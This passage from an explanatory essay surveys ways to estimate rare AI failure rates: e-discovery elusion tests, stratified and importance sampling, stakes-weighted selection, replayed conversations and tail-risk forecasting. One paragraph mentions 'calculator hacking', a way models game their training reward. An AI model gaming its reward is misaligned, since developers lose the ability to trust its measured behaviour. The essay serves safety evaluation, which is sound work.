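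Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They check the search with an elusion test, in which the company reviews a random sample of its null set, the documents that matched no search term or that reviewers had judged irrelevant. The law firm Sidley describes the test in its summary of a patent case about a fan worn round the neck. According to the ruling, published by FindLaw, one company in the case sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones. That suggests about 490 missed documents in all, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1,550.

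This may be good enough for a lawsuit. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a court that found an elusion test reasonable and proportional, and let the other side ask for more documents if the test turned any up. But a sample of that size would be useless for the household-product questions. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that vendors who advertise a 2 per cent margin of error at 95 per cent confidence simply mean a random sample of 2,400. With the 90 per cent filter, a sample of 2,400 unflagged queries has about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing even one missed household-product question.

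A low elusion rate can also be misleading. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1 per cent of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the relevant items the filter missed make up at most 0.5 per cent of all items, so the filter may have found only half of the relevant ones. For household products, a filter that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 0.001 per cent.

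### Stratified and importance sampling

A developer can combine flagged and unflagged queries in one estimate by stratified sampling. This means dividing the queries into groups called strata, sampling each at its own rate, and weighting each result by the size of the stratum. If stratum s makes up a share W_s of all queries, and b_s of the n_s queries sampled from it are household-product questions with bad answers, then the estimated share of all queries that are such failures is

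Σ W_s · b_s/n_s.

With the 90 per cent filter, flagged queries make up 0.1009 per cent of traffic. Suppose the developer reviews 33,500 flagged and 33,500 unflagged queries, and finds 30 failures in the first group and none in the second. The estimated failure rate is then 0.0000009 of all queries, or 9 per cent of the class. A single failure in the unflagged sample would have added 0.00003 to that estimate, three times the size of the entire class. The method is right on average over many audits, but the developer's single audit can be far off.

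Importance sampling allows a different selection rate for every query. The developer draws queries from a proposal, a distribution that favours likely failures, and corrects for this with weights. Let u(x) be the probability of query x in use, v(x) its probability under the proposal, and h(x) equal 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With n draws, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ h(x_i) · u(x_i)/v(x_i).

A query that the proposal distribution draws a thousand times as often as users ask it counts for a thousandth as much in the estimate. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can draw every query that users might ask and the model would fail on.

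Suppose 90 per cent of household-product questions name the chemicals directly and 10 per cent describe them indirectly. The predictor fails on 2 per cent of the direct questions and half of the indirect ones, so the true class failure rate is 6.8 per cent. The table shows what 1,000 draws from four proposals would typically give. Each proposal draws only household-product questions, which is allowed because other queries can't be failures of this kind.

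| Indirect questions in the proposal | Weight of a direct question | Weight of an indirect question | Typical estimate of the class failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000018 | 0.000002 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 6.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.000009 | 0.01 | 1.8% |
| 0% | 0.000009 | None | 1.8% |

With the third proposal, about 95 per cent of audits draw no indirect failure and estimate about 1.8 per cent. Almost all the others draw exactly one, and its enormous weight pushes the estimate above 100 per cent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal produces many more failures than ordinary sampling. With the last proposal, every audit misses the indirect failures, and the developer would see no sign of this in the results. Repeating the audit would give about 1.8 per cent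 again, with an ever smaller margin of error.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020), which deals with evaluating classifiers when one class is extremely rare, notes that importance sampling is generally considered better than stratified sampling at reducing variance. But importance sampling needs weights that depend on how likely the public is to ask each question, which nobody knows. A developer can avoid this problem by sampling from logged queries and choosing each one's selection rate, because the weights then depend only on those rates. This works only if the logs contain the failure and the developer gives every logged query some chance of selection, including those that look harmless.

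### Selecting by stakes

Financial auditors have long sampled in proportion to the money at risk. ACCA's *Audit sampling* describes one such method, monetary-unit sampling, as a value-weighted selection. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* explains that the auditor selects individual units of money, not whole items, so larger items are more likely to be selected. A £10,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be checked as a £100 one.

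A developer could sample queries in proportion to the harm that a bad answer might do. Household-product questions make up only 0.001 per cent of queries, but if a bad answer to one could do 10,000 times as much harm as a bad answer to an ordinary query, they would account for about 9 per cent of the total potential harm. Collecting 299 of them would then take about 3,300 draws, compared with 30 million when sampling by frequency.

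Monetary-unit sampling is harder to apply to queries than to invoices, because a ledger lists the value of every invoice, while someone has to estimate the stakes of every query. The method also tends to miss amounts that the ledger understates. AccountingTools notes that it will probably not select small recorded amounts, and Ciferi's *What is monetary unit sampling?*, a guide for auditors, warns that items recorded at zero or missing from the ledger have no chance of selection. The guide recommends a different method for finding unrecorded debts.

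A guardrail's most serious errors are those in which it underestimates the risk. If the developer used the guardrail's own risk estimates to select outputs for checking, an output with a 1 per cent risk that the guardrail rated at 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times less likely to be selected than it should be. The developer therefore has to estimate the stakes from another source, such as the subject of the query. Setting a minimum stake for every query would give the underestimated ones some chance of selection, but the higher the minimum, the closer the method gets to ordinary random sampling.

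### Written test sets

The cheapest way to get 299 household-product questions is to ask chemists to write them. The chemists can also include products that have just gone on sale, which wouldn't appear in a log of past queries. But the failure rate on these questions applies to the chemists' mix of questions, which may differ from users'. If 99 per cent of the chemists' questions named the chemicals directly, the predictor from the last example would fail on only 2.5 per cent of the test, although it fails on 6.8 per cent of users' questions. If the chemists had deliberately written hard questions, the measured failure rate could instead be far too high.

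Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model rewrite harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia about once in a million attempts, but to a rewrite with much the same meaning 19 per cent of the time.

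A sample of real questions can partly correct a written test. If a tenth of the questions in the real sample are indirect, the developer can weight the chemists' questions so that indirect ones count for a tenth of the result. This works only for differences the developer has noticed, and only if the chemists' questions within each group resemble the real ones. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), defining the intended use and modelling how inputs vary are among the tasks that become much harder with language models than with traditional software.

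Another option is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rates to predict how common each kind would be after release. They also made predictions from difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Among misbehaviours that both methods covered and whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the replayed conversations got the direction of the change right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for predictions from the difficult prompts.

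The predicted rates were less reliable. For calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward, replaying conversations gave a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what users asked. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model was about as accurate overall.

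Replaying also has the sample-size problem of any random sample of traffic. Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003 per cent for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour. A predictor could answer every household-product question badly and stay below that threshold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a supplement to targeted tests.

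### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Several groups have tried to estimate how often a model will misbehave. Their methods use far fewer samples than would be needed to observe the misbehaviour, so they all have to assume something about failures nobody has seen.

Wu and Hilton tested four methods of estimating how often a model would output a rare token, using models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. For each model and kind of input, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities of at most 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have missed the token.

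Two of the methods used importance sampling, which meant sampling more heavily from inputs likely to produce the token. These did best, but they can count only failures that appear in their samples. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output would be practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if the outputs behave like random ones.

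The other two methods could produce an estimate without finding such an input. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the network's internal state just before the output into two parts and paired each first part with every second part. This makes n² artificial states from n real ones, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of favouring the token and both are needed, the estimate is one in a million, but the true figure could be close to 1 in 1,000 if both parts tend to favour the token at the same time. The other method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, and did barely better than guessing the same number every time.

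Many of the estimates were exactly zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's method reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The altered copies have to be realistic, so the method depends on a statistical model of the network's normal internal states, and the estimate will be wrong if that model is wrong about unusual states.

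All these experiments used small models, artificial inputs and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton note that a developer worried about a particular token could filter it out, and that the behaviours that worry people probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studies a more practical task, school maths problems whose numbers can be changed. It found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the failures, and estimated error rates using a method that learns to sample from these inputs. For models with error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, the standard error was about 1 per cent of the estimate. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, plain sampling would need about 100 million problems to match that precision. The method relies on failures following a pattern it can learn from those already found, so it could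 miss an isolated failure elsewhere.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a staged search to whole prompts. Their method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 replies, it estimated how often models would produce extremely long outputs. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution defined partly by a separate language model, and changing that model can change the estimate substantially. Eshra and colleagues say the results are reference measures for comparing models and don't show how common the behaviour is in use.

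### Forecasting from the worst queries

A chatbot can give different answers to the same query, so a query that gets a safe answer today may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

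To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability e into a score, −ln(−ln e). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 about 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

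They tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

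Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right about three quarters of the time when predicting whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50 per cent.

The forecast assumes that test queries and queries in use come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already follow the same pattern as the extreme ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set might be too small to capture the extreme tail, which is a serious limitation for a rare class. A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 99 per cent chance of containing no household-product questions, so the line would be fitted to the scores of ten queries about other subjects. The forecast would be right about household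 products only if the predictor's failures on them happened to follow the same line. Starting with 1,000 household-product questions would be much safer, but the developer would have to find them first.

Measuring a small elicitation probability normally takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by importance sampling over answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For a probability of about 1 in 10,000, they needed only 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, there would be a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

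The experiments covered five models and 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The importance-sampling estimates mostly agreed with the rates measured from those 10,000 answers, but the comparison left out requests that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The experiments therefore give little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates, some as low as 5 in a trillion.

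This method assumes that the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. Mixing the two models keeps every answer the original could give possible, but as the importance-sampling example showed, a possible kind of failure can still be absent from almost every sample. Angell and colleagues also need access to the model's weights and rely on another language model to recognize harm.

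They then used their estimates to forecast the worst query in a larger set, and the forecasts were close. But they had split 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests at random into a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every query in the deployment set was therefore probably a rewording of a request in the test set, which is much easier to forecast than a query on a new subject.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without making an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift effort to partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. This should help when danger builds gradually through an answer, but less when it depends on a single late word, such as "safe" instead of "toxic". *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead changes the model, with training meant to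 make forecasts of its worst behaviour from a few tasks more accurate. This, too, could fail on a kind of task absent from training.

The Scientist AI predictor always answers the same query in the same way, so sampling many answers to one question would not help. Its developer would have to search across questions and would need someone who could recognize a wrong probability.
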